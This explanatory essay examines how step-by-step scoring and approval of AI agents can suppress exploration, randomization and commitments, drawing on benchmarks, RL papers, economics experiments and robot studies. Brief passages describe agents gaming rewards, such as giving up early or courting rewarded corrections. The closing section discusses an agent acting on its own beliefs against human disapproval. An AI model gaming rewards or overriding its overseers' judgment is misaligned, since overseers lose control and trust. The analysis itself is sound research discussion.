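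For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. A step scores +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Noticing and fixing an earlier error scores +1. Opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable scores 0, because Fan and colleagues did not want to penalize necessary trial and error. After a mistake, every step that depends on it scores −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

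| Task | Wrong steps in successful runs | Neutral steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 14.0% | 3.7% | 64.6% |
| GAIA: web research | 12.4% | 6.7% | 62.6% |
| τ²-Bench: customer service | 8.0% | 2.6% | 48.0% |
| BFCL: calls to software functions | 3.8% | 4.3% | 31.9% |

Combining these percentages with the number and average length of the runs gives roughly 2,800 wrong steps. About 270 of them, or one in ten, were in successful runs, so punishing every wrong step would mostly punish steps from failed runs. It is unclear from these figures how many of the 270 helped. Some may have been useful attempts, and others may have been mistakes that didn't stop the agent from succeeding. The annotators also had the complete runs and reference solutions, which an overseer approving actions as they happen would not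 have.

An agent can have a high share of correct steps and still perform poorly. The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Stronger models kept trying and made more mistakes. Rewarding the average step score in training could therefore teach an agent to give up early.

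Fan and colleagues also asked 20 language models to predict the human labels. The best, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6% of them but located the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. A closer analysis of two of the models found that neutral steps were the hardest to classify, and that the models more often called them correct than wrong. These models are therefore more likely to reward steps that achieve nothing than to penalize exploration. Even perfect predictions would not fully protect exploration under this scheme, because an agent that always takes the highest-scored action will choose any step scored +1 over one scored 0.

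Step scores were most useful when combined with a judgement of the outcome. Fan and colleagues used judges to choose between eight runs on GAIA tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge, picking a run it predicted would succeed gave 56.6% correct answers, picking the run with the highest share of positive steps gave 54.7%, and using step scores to choose among the runs it predicted would succeed gave 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, so the improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% would be four tasks. For all five judges, choosing by the share of positive steps worked better than choosing by their number, probably because a count favours long runs.

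There is much less evidence on what happens when agents train on step scores. Fan and colleagues trained a judge on their labels, but not an agent, and Dihan's experiment with a programming agent used step scores only to select actions. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses step scores to train models that search for documents while they reason. Its scorer has to check both the logic of a step and whether the retrieved text supports it.

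Some ways of scoring agents are biased against detours. *DynSTEER* (2026) points out that many evaluators compare a run with a single reference path, which penalizes legitimate exploration whenever a task has several solutions. A designer can instead test recovery directly, as *ParaRecover* (2026) does by giving agents flawed runs and checking whether they can find the wrong step and decide how to continue.

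Designers should also separate harmful steps from those that merely fail. In Fan and colleagues' scheme, a step can score −1 because the agent misread a search result or because it broke a company's rules. The agent can recover from a misread result, so a progress score that compares its prospects before and after the step is enough. A forbidden refund or a deleted file may be impossible to undo, so a reviewer has to assess the action before it runs, and later progress should not make up for it.

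## Actions taken to learn something

A model that proposes 12 to find out whether 12 is too small uses the result in the next step. The results of other trials help only after the run ends, so the run's score can't include their benefit.

An agent gathers information when it runs a diagnostic test, looks through an unfamiliar folder or asks a clarifying question. The information improves later steps of the same run, so its benefit is part of the action value and a far-sighted overseer can score it. During training, a learner also tries actions to improve its policy. Such a trial may make the current run worse, and the improvement appears in later runs, so even an overseer who waits for the current run's final outcome won't see it.

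### A known option and an unknown one

Suppose an agent chooses each turn between a known option that gives a reward of 0.6 and an unknown option that gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The unknown option is equally likely to be good, with a 0.9 probability of success, or bad, with a 0.1 probability of success. Its expected reward for a single turn is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the known option is better for a single turn.

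Over ten turns, the agent can try the unknown option once, stay with it after a success and leave it after a failure. The probability that the option is good and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that it is bad and succeeds is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The probability that the option is good is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 after a success and, by the same reasoning, 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 after a failure.

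| First try | Probability | Value of the unknown option per turn afterwards | Better choice | Value of the other nine turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | Stay | 9 × 0.82 = 7.38 |
| Failure | 0.5 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 | Leave | 9 × 0.6 = 5.40 |

Trying the unknown option first yields an expected 0.5 + 0.5 × 7.38 + 0.5 × 5.40 = 6.89 over ten turns, compared with 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 for always taking the known option. The first turn yields 0.1 less than the known option would, but each later turn yields 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.71 on average, a gain of 0.11. Even with two turns, trying the unknown option is slightly better, at 1.21 against 1.20.

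Like the diagnostic test, the trial is worthwhile only if the agent acts on the result. Otherwise it is worth 0.5 + 5.4 = 5.9, less than the 6.0 from the known option. Even an overseer who expects the agent to act on the result may put the trial off. If the agent will try the unknown option next turn anyway, taking the known option now is worth 0.6 + 0.5 + 8 × 0.71 = 6.78. That is only 0.11 less than trying at once, so a small scoring error can postpone the trial. If the same error recurs every turn, the trial never happens, and the total is 0.89 lower than if the agent had tried at once.

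If the ten turns are instead ten separate training runs, the learner can still gain 0.89 over the series, but the unknown option's expected score in the first run is 0.5, below the known option's 0.6. Scoring whole runs doesn't change this, because each run is only one turn long.

### Low scores and refusals

The low score is correct for that first run, because a user who wants the best result now should get the known option. The score also does little harm if the learner chooses what to try by some other means, such as a rule to try an untested option in a fixed share of training runs. The overseer then scores the result, and a good option soon gets higher scores.

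In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) separate exploration from scoring in RLHF. For each prompt, their system samples 16 replies and shows the rater the pair for which 100 slightly different reward estimates disagree most about which reply will win. In a task that asked for the sentiment of a comment, for instance, "positive" against "Neutral" was an informative pair, while "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" was not. The losing reply gets a low score, but the comparison still improves the reward model.

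This system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. A large reward model made the comparisons in place of human raters, and part of the gain came from updating the models continually instead of once. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset can't adapt its comparisons to what the model has learned.

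Low labels do more harm when only the policy being trained supplies new attempts, because the policy gradually stops taking low-scored actions. Refusing permission stops them at once. If an overseer who looks one turn ahead has to approve every action, the agent never tries the unknown option. After 1,000 turns the overseer still thinks that option is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agent has earned 600. One trial at the start would have raised the expected total to 0.5 + 999 × 0.71, or about 710.

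When an overseer wrongly approves a bad action, the agent tries it and the overseer learns from the failure, but when the overseer wrongly refuses a good action, nothing happens that could correct the mistake. The record of approved actions may then look excellent because it doesn't show what the refused actions would have achieved. A designer who trains an automatic approver on the overseer's decisions will copy the mistaken refusals along with the sound ones.

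### Language models that settle too early

Language models often explore too little even when nobody scores their steps. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a limited number of queries to find the best solution to a problem. In one task, the model searched a tree of hidden rewards. Some branches started well but soon levelled off, and the highest rewards were on branches that started badly. With 36 queries, GPT-5 reached 58% of the highest possible reward. A program of a few lines, which chose where to look at random but favoured promising branches, reached 94%. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% and the program reached 97%.

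Simple programs also beat all the tested models in the other two tasks. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent attempts and keeping the best result helped the models, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that it can't help an ideal searcher in these tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now.

The same early commitment appeared in other experiments. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and often kept choosing the worse one to the end. More randomness does not necessarily help. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that making a model's word choice more random mainly changed how its behaviour looked and left its underlying strategy much the same.

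Training for task success may be part of the cause. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, let agents explore simulated environments without a task and measured what share of the important places, objects and possible actions they discovered. Agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to familiar states. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) likewise attributes agents' poor knowledge of their surroundings to training that favours finishing in few steps. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points to growing evidence that current reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen behaviour the original model could already produce.

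The agents in these experiments earned rewards by completing tasks, not by getting human approval for single actions, so the experiments can't show how much exploration step-by-step approval removes. But the agents explored too little even without step-by-step approval, so removing it would not be enough to fix under-exploration.

Step scores can encourage exploration. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proposes rewarding the sound opening steps of a failed solution and penalizing only the steps from the first error onward. The model then keeps returning to the sound opening and trying different ways to continue. This assumes that the scorer can tell an error from a useful detour.

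### Human corrections to robots

People who supervise robots can replace a robot's action with their own, which both refuses that action and demonstrates another. Researchers often assume that people intervene as soon as they see a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks.

Measured against the best available action, the robot's actions just before an intervention were about as good as its actions at other times. The overseers intervened when progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. They therefore tolerated individual poor moves and judged a stretch of behaviour, which is evidence against a universal bias towards judging single steps. This evidence is limited because there were only eight overseers and a failed grasp in a simulator does no damage.

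The corrections were often poor. They were worse than deliberate demonstrations by the same kind of people, and the actions the robot eventually learned were at least as good in the same situations. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion about where to explore. The robot gets a bonus for the corrected action but can abandon it if the task reward is low. They also don't count the bonus toward the value of earlier actions, because otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to receive a rewarded correction.

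This method succeeded in 15 of 30 test runs on a task that required two robot arms to put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag. The best competing method never completed the task.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that stepping in at every minor mistake slowed training because the robot came to rely on help, though this comes from practical experience rather than a measured comparison. The paper does give measured success rates for hanging a decorative knot. When a robot learned the task purely by imitation, its success rate fell to 40% as imperfect corrections accumulated. A robot that stayed close to the human corrections only where people acted consistently, and otherwise relied more on its own experience, reached 100%.

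### Paying people to explore

Economists have studied a similar problem among employees. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, considers a worker who can use a familiar method or a new one in each of two periods. Let p be the familiar method's chance of success, e the new method's expected chance at first, and q its expected chance after one success. Trying the new method first, and keeping it only if it succeeds, is worth more when

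e + eq + (1 − e)p ≥ 2p, or equivalently e ≥ p/(1 + q − p).

If we treat the known option's payment of 0.6 as a 60% chance of earning 1, the threshold is 0.6/(1 + 0.82 − 0.6), or about 0.49, just below the unknown option's 0.5.

The employer sees whether the worker succeeds but not which method the worker used. Paying for success in the first period would favour the familiar method, which succeeds more often at first. Manso shows that the cheapest contract that encourages exploration pays nothing for first-period success and rewards success in the second period.

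Sometimes the employer should also pay for an early failure. With the numbers above, a first-period failure has probability 0.5 if the worker explores and 0.4 otherwise, a ratio of 1.25. Two successes in a row have probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41 if the worker explores and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 otherwise, a ratio of 1.14. An early failure is therefore stronger evidence that the worker explored. If the worker is otherwise tempted to keep to the familiar method, the employer should pay something for an early failure, and also reward two successes so that the worker doesn't idle.

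Motivating exploration through a series of one-period contracts costs more than through a long-term contract, and in some cases it isn't possible at all. An overseer of an artificial agent has an easier task because they can see the agent's actions. They can reward a sensible trial whatever its result, instead of rewarding failure, which the agent could produce on purpose.

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, recipe and price. A letter from the previous manager described a fairly profitable strategy in the business district. The best location was a school, but it needed a very different recipe and price. Participants received customer feedback only about locations they tried. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different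 kinds of pay.

| Pay | Share who ended at the best location |
|---|---|
| Half of the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of the profits from the last ten periods | 80% |
| The same, but the job ends after ten periods if profits are low | 45% |
| The same, but with compensation if the job ends early | 65% |

Tolerating failure helped but was not enough. Only 55% of participants on a fixed wage kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on later profits. The threat of losing the job early removed most of the benefit of tolerating failure, because participants could keep the job by following the old manager's advice, which was safer than exploring.

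The first row needs more cautious interpretation. Its participants also gained from later profits, yet they explored least. Ederer and Manso found that the more risk-averse among them did worse, but an agent trained to maximize its average return is not risk-averse. The result is better evidence about how people, including overseers, react to early losses than about how an artificial agent would learn. Huang (2025) registered a replication with at least 523 participants in China and the United States, which was still under way in March 2026.

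### Budgets, scores for information and limits

An overseer can protect exploration by agreeing in advance how many steps, or how much time or money, the agent may spend on it. Ye and colleagues give an agent a fixed number of steps to investigate its surroundings before it receives a task. The agent then summarizes what it found and uses the summary while working. They report that agents trained to explore perform better on the tasks that follow.

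The budget should include a stopping rule. In the ten-turn example, one failed try is enough reason to stop. A second try would have an immediate expected value of 0.18. Even if it revealed for certain whether the option was good, the nine remaining turns would be worth only 0.18 + 8 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 5.22, less than the 5.4 from using the known option for all nine.

A second remedy is to reward agents directly for gathering information. Ye and colleagues alternate between training runs that reward task success and runs that reward the share of discoveries on a prepared list that the agent makes. This needs no human judgement during training, but someone has to write the list or a program that generates it. Every discovery also counts equally, so an agent can get as much reward for finding an irrelevant object as for finding the one it will need.

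A better measure is how much the information improves later decisions. The first try of the unknown option has an information value of 9 × 0.11 = 0.99 and a loss of 0.1, which gives the net gain of 0.89. Overseers can rarely calculate this, but they can ask the agent what it will do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, the information has no value for the task, however uncertain the result is. The overseer also learns from these answers which later actions to assume when scoring the diagnostic test.

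Limits on irreversible actions make both remedies safer. Zhao and colleagues restricted where their robots could move but let them rotate freely, so the robots could explore without an overseer judging every motion in advance. Similarly, a software agent can experiment on a copy of the data without access to the original. Manso notes that exploration is worth more in a team because everyone benefits from a discovery. If 100 copies of an agent each have ten turns and share what they learn, one trial run before the others begin informs the remaining 999 turns.

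### When an overseer should refuse

All these calculations assume that the agent can continue after a failure. Suppose instead that a failure of the unknown option shuts the system down permanently. If the agent tries it once and returns to the known option after a success, the ten turns are worth 0.5 × (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 3.2, compared with 6.0 for never trying it. A longer horizon makes the trial look worse, because a failure then loses more turns.

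A small chance of disaster can justify refusing a trial. If each trial also has a probability d of causing a loss L, the overseer should refuse when d × L exceeds the expected gain of 0.89. When d is one in a thousand, this means refusing if the loss would be above 890.

The overseer seldom knows d, the probability that the action causes a disaster, and trying the action is a dangerous way to find out. To be 95% confident that d is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 trials without a disaster, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If d is one in a thousand, that many trials would cause at least one disaster about 95% of the time. In this case the overseer is right to prevent the agent from collecting the evidence, and should look for it in simulations, isolated copies or records of past accidents.

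Overseers could use this argument to refuse almost anything, because they can imagine a disaster after any unfamiliar action, and refusing it prevents anyone from checking whether they were right. They should therefore have to name the failure they fear, explain why nobody could undo it, and say what evidence would change their minds. An overseer could easily meet that standard when refusing to let an agent experiment on the only copy of a database, but not when refusing an hour-long diagnostic test that changes nothing.

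## Randomized strategies and commitments

Even a well-informed overseer can undervalue randomization, but this does no harm in the standard setting, where a single agent sees the full state and rewards add up over steps. Choosing randomly between two actions yields a weighted average of their action values, which can't exceed the larger value, so always taking the better action is at least as good.

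This argument assumes that the action values don't depend on the agent's habits and that the agent knows which state it is in. The first assumption fails when an opponent studies the agent, and the second fails when the agent's observations are limited. A limit on average behaviour can also make a mixture the best policy. Suppose an agent can handle each task with a large model, which earns 10 and costs 4, or a small one, which earns 4 and costs 1, and its average cost may not exceed 2. Always using the small model earns 4 per task, and always using the large one exceeds the limit. Using the large model for a third of the tasks costs 2 and earns 6 on average. An agent that keeps count could use the large model on every third task instead of choosing at random, but either way a single use doesn't show whether the agent is within the limit.

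### The guard's best mixture

An opponent changes the problem for the guard who can check only one of two doors each night. The goods behind the first door are worth 3, and those behind the second are worth 1. An intruder knows the guard's habits but not which door the guard will check tonight. The intruder tries one door and takes the goods if the guard is at the other. If the guard checks the first door with probability q, the intruder expects to gain 3(1 − q) from the first door and q from the second, and picks the door with the higher expected value.

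| Chance of checking the first door | Loss if the intruder tries the first door | Loss if the intruder tries the second door | Loss against an intruder who knows the habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Checking the first door 75% of the time is best, and choosing a door by a fair coin flip is worse than always guarding the more valuable goods. The intruder's best reply is also to randomize, trying the first door 25% of the time. Against this intruder, a guard at the first door loses 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 on average, and a guard at the second loses 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Any mixture of the two checks also scores −0.75, so the guard has no reason, based on these scores, to stay at 75%.

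If the guard drifts to checking the first door 90% of the time, the intruder eventually notices and always tries the second. Checking the second door then scores 0, and checking the first scores −1. An agent that takes the top-scored action will check only the second door, which exposes the goods worth 3, so the intruder switches back to the first. In a game like this, where one side's loss is the other's gain, the guard's choices averaged over many rounds can approach 75%, but the guard is still predictable on any one night. An overseer can avoid this cycle by scoring the probability itself, using the last column of the table.

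### A corridor whose cells look alike

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which an agent needs to randomize even though it has no opponent. A corridor has three cells, with the goal to the right of the third, and every move has a reward of −1. In the first and third cells the actions "left" and "right" work normally, except that going left from the first cell leaves the agent where it is. In the second cell the two actions are reversed. The agent can't tell the cells apart, so its whole policy is the probability p of choosing "right".

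An agent that always chooses "right" bounces between the first two cells forever, and one that always chooses "left" never leaves the first. For probabilities in between, the expected return from the first cell is

V(start) = −(4 − 2p)/(p(1 − p)).

This is highest at p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, where the agent needs 11.7 moves on average. With p = 0.5 it needs 12.

Accurate step scores can ruin this policy. An overseer who sees the cells might score each move by the return it leads to if the agent then takes the shortest route. In the first cell, for example, "right" scores −3 and "left" −4. Over the cells visited by an agent that starts with p = 0.5, "right" averages −3.00 and "left" about −3.17. If the agent then always takes the action with the higher average, it goes right every time and never reaches the goal.

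Here, giving the agent more information is better than teaching it to randomize. An agent that remembers how many moves it has made can reach the goal in three moves by going right, left, then right. Memory would not help the guard, because the intruder can learn a fixed sequence too.

### Variety across many replies

A language model that answers the same prompt several times is often in the same position as the corridor agent, because it generates each reply without access to the others. Suppose method X solves 60% of problems, method Y solves the other 40%, and the model can't predict which method a problem needs.

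| Policy | Solved with one try | Solved with four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always use X | 60% | 60% |
| Use X or Y with equal probability | 50% | 94% |

The mixture picks the right method half the time, so all four tries fail with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. An overseer who scores single attempts gives X an average of 0.6 and Y an average of 0.4, and training on those scores gradually eliminates Y. The model needs to randomize only when the tries are independent. If it could see its failed attempts, it could try X and then Y and solve every problem within two tries.

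In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested whether ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant, makes models predictable. They compared Llama 3.1 before and after several kinds of post-training. The models played rock-paper-scissors and a game in which they picked one of several places to hide from a seeker. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities and chose the best reply for that round. The table gives results for the versions with 70 billion parameters.

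| Model | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses, in percentage points | Hiding: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Before post-training | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tulu, trained on example answers | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tulu, then trained on preferences | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tulu, complete post-training | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Meta's own post-training | −50.1 | 31.0% |

Few real opponents can read a model's probabilities, so the loss in practice is smaller than these figures suggest. West and Potts also note that worse play may be good for safety, since mixed strategies are mostly useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

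Preference scores are only part of the cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw from a stated distribution and measured how much probability would have to move to match it. For OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the error was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The error had therefore grown before any scoring began. Mistral's instruction-tuned model, trained without RLHF, had an error of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model. But more training on computer code did not raise Qwen2.5's error.

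Creative writing shows a similar loss of diversity. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a Tulu model's poems differed in meaning. Diversity fell from 45.4% before post-training to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after training on preferences. The evidence conflicts on which training stages reduce diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on examples preserved diversity and only the preference stage reduced it. In all these studies the models changed in several ways at once, so the share of the loss caused by scoring replies separately is unknown.

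### Why ties don't last

If two replies are equally good, training might be expected to leave their proportions alone. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why it often doesn't. In an idealized model of learning, the probabilities of outcomes i and j change according to

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

where A is an outcome's advantage over the current average. When both outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster, because the agent produces it more often and so reinforces it more often.

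If a good reply starts at 30%, an equally good one at 20% and a bad one at 50%, the two good replies reach about 80% and 19% by the time the equation has reduced the bad one to about 1%. The ratio between the good replies grows from 1.5 to 4.3, even though the overseer scores them identically throughout.

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch, which makes the final probabilities proportional to reward. In a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training put most of the probability on one region, while their method covered all four. This suits a designer who wants equal coverage of equally good answers. But it would not find the guard's mixture, because it would give two checks with equal scores equal probability, and choosing between them with a fair coin loses 1.5.

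Developers more commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, known as a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence it uses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Here π₀ is the original model, R(y) is the reward for reply y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Replies with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so the two good replies would stay at 3 to 2. A KL penalty can therefore preserve a good mixture that the original model already has, but it can't create one.

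A KL penalty can also lower a model's success rate. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty kept a small model's solutions diverse on the planning task PantryPlan, where at least one of eight tries succeeded 82.5% of the time. On the task MathIR, the same penalty reduced that success rate to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed correct solutions the model had found earlier.

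Even the KL penalty protects only real ties, and annotators may break those ties by favoring typical text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people prefer such text because it is familiar and easy to process. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that annotators had rated equally correct and estimated how typical each reply was, using two models without post-training. Annotators rated the more typical replies as more helpful, and the estimated weight α of typicality was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. Part of this preference could be justified, because typical replies may also be clearer than others that are equally correct.

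The preference adds α · log π₀(y) to the reward, whatever its source. In the formula above, this raises the original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the ratio between the good replies grows from 1.5 to 1.5⁶ ≈ 11. The less typical reply's share of the pair's probability falls to 8%, even though nobody thinks it less useful. Results from poetry suggest that annotators do undervalue originality. In West and Potts's small contest, the model without post-training wrote the most original poem on all four topics, but people's preferences correlated with how pleasant a poem was (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

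### Describing the mixture

Models can often state the distribution they should produce, even when their choices don't follow it. When Jang and colleagues asked a model to choose option A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, yet it could state the correct proportions when asked to describe them. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it wrote down the probabilities.

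Verbalized sampling uses this ability by asking the model for several replies with a probability for each. With this method, the diversity of the Tulu model's poems stayed at around 30% after preference training, about two thirds of the original level. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes 3.01 with verbalized sampling and 1.83 with ordinary prompts.

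The same approach can make randomization visible to someone who approves single steps. The guard could propose "check the first door with probability 0.75" and let a random-number generator choose the door. The proposal is one action, so the overseer can score it by the loss it allows. This works only if the intruder can't see the draw and the overseer accepts whichever door comes up.

### Scoring a set of attempts

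A designer can also train the probabilities directly, but giving a whole set of replies one score may teach the model nothing. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains that GRPO samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average, so a shared score leaves no differences to learn from. Dividing the replies into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups did not reduce the median error on the main training tasks.

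Their solution gives each reply a score that depends on the rest of the group:

score(x) = 2 × (target probability of x − share of the other replies that chose x).

For the guard, the target for the first door is 75%. If the guard checks it in 90% of the other samples, one more check of the first door scores 2 × (0.75 − 0.90) = −0.3, and a check of the second door scores 2 × (0.25 − 0.10) = +0.3. If the first door's share is below 75%, the signs reverse, so the scores push the policy back toward the target. Scores for single actions can keep a policy random, provided they account for how often the policy chooses each action and somebody has worked out the target.

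Arabi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. Its error beyond what chance alone would produce fell by 79% on most of the distributions used in training and by 36% on five unfamiliar types. General knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed, though in a separate run on opinion surveys and draws from an urn, the model lost 2.1 points on a general knowledge test.

When the aim is to solve a problem at least once, the designer doesn't need a target distribution. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, convert it into a score for each attempt, and a failed attempt can get credit when others succeed. With eight attempts and k = 4, a correct attempt always scores 0.5. A wrong one scores about 0.36 if two of the eight are correct, and 0.5 if five are. Once a problem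 has enough correct attempts, repeating the method that works earns no extra reward. Training then concentrates on problems the model rarely solves, such as those that need method Y when the model nearly always uses X.

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on mathematics problems with different values of k.

| Model | Trained for | Solved with one try | Solved with 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
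| Gemma 2 | One try | 22.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 | Eight tries | 20.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | One try | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | Eight tries | 48.6% | 61.9% |

Training for a set of attempts raised scores by five to six points with 16 tries and lowered them by 1.5 to 2.5 points with one, a milder version of the trade-off between always using X and mixing. This trade-off may be avoidable, since Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, started from models already trained on single attempts and raised pass@k without any loss on the first try. They argue that single-attempt rewards make a model conservative, because an unfamiliar approach with a good idea in it still earns nothing if the answer is wrong. Variety during training can then improve single answers later, a benefit that comes from exploration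 rather than from a permanently random policy.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning, without such a correction, raised the agent's average success rate, but given many tries, the agent solved fewer task configurations than it had before training. All of the configurations had appeared in training, so the agent had lost useful behaviour. Set-level scores also have technical problems. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that Walder and Karkhanis's formulas can overestimate advantages, and proposes a version whose advantages average zero.

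### Do people dislike random choices?

An overseer might also mark down a random choice simply because it is random. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) offers some indirect evidence. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, people often approved of giving everyone treatment A, or everyone treatment B, but disapproved of assigning A and B at random to find out which was better.

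Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the analysis. They hold that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition, which could look like a dislike of experiments when ratings are averaged. If half the participants rate A at 5 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse, each treatment averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment by the treatment they like less, it averages 1, even though nobody objects to randomization. When they corrected for this, the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

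Meyer's group responded with new studies designed to separate the two explanations. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) conclude that some people object to an experiment even when they approve of both treatments in it. This finding is evidence against the claim that people object to experiments only because they object to the worst condition, but that may still explain many individual cases.

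Even if participants did dislike experiments, they may have objected to experimenting on people rather than to the use of chance. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes the 2019 paper as reporting that the effect persisted when every option, including those participants approved of, treated people unequally at random. If this explanation is right, overseers would be more likely to mark down an agent's experiments than its random choices. None of these studies involved scoring an artificial agent, but a designer could test this directly by asking overseers to rate the same action with and without being told that the agent chose it at random.

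### Commitments that cost something when they fall due

A commitment can lose its value under step-by-step approval for a similar reason. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 100. On heads, Omega pays the agent 10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent whose policy is to pay expects 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, while one that refuses gets nothing.

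Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses 100 and brings no later benefit. An overseer who scores the payment at that point gives it −100, and knowing more about its consequences would not raise the score. The gain comes only if the coin lands heads, in which case the agent never has to pay. Everyday promises are usually easier to score because people trust the agent less after it breaks one, and a far-sighted overseer can include that loss in the action's value.

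The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski took up this kind of case in *Policy Alignment* (2018). Demski proposes that an agent should choose the action a that maximizes

E_H[U_H | the agent does a when its information is e],

where U_H is the human's utility and E_H is an average taken with the human's own probabilities. The human hasn't observed e, so this formula evaluates a rule for what to do in that situation, including the rule's effect on anyone who predicts it. The alternative is an agent that learns what the human values and then pursues it according to the agent's own beliefs.

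Demski separates the two designs by replacing the coin with a digit of pi. The agent has a million digits in memory from the start and knows that this one came out badly, so by its own beliefs it should refuse to pay. The human knows only the first hundred digits, so to them the digit could still go either way, and they want the agent to pay. In another of Demski's examples, the agent is convinced that a plan will serve human values, the human expects it to do harm, and there is no time to test who is right. An agent that relies on its own beliefs carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned agent doesn't.

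Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this wastes what the agent knows. If the agent knows the winning lottery numbers but has no chance to explain how it knows them, it should buy the ticket even though the human would disapprove. Demski replied that the answer depends on whether the human trusts the agent's beliefs about lotteries. If the human considers them reliable, they will approve of a rule to buy whenever the agent is confident. Otherwise, they have no reason to want the purchase.

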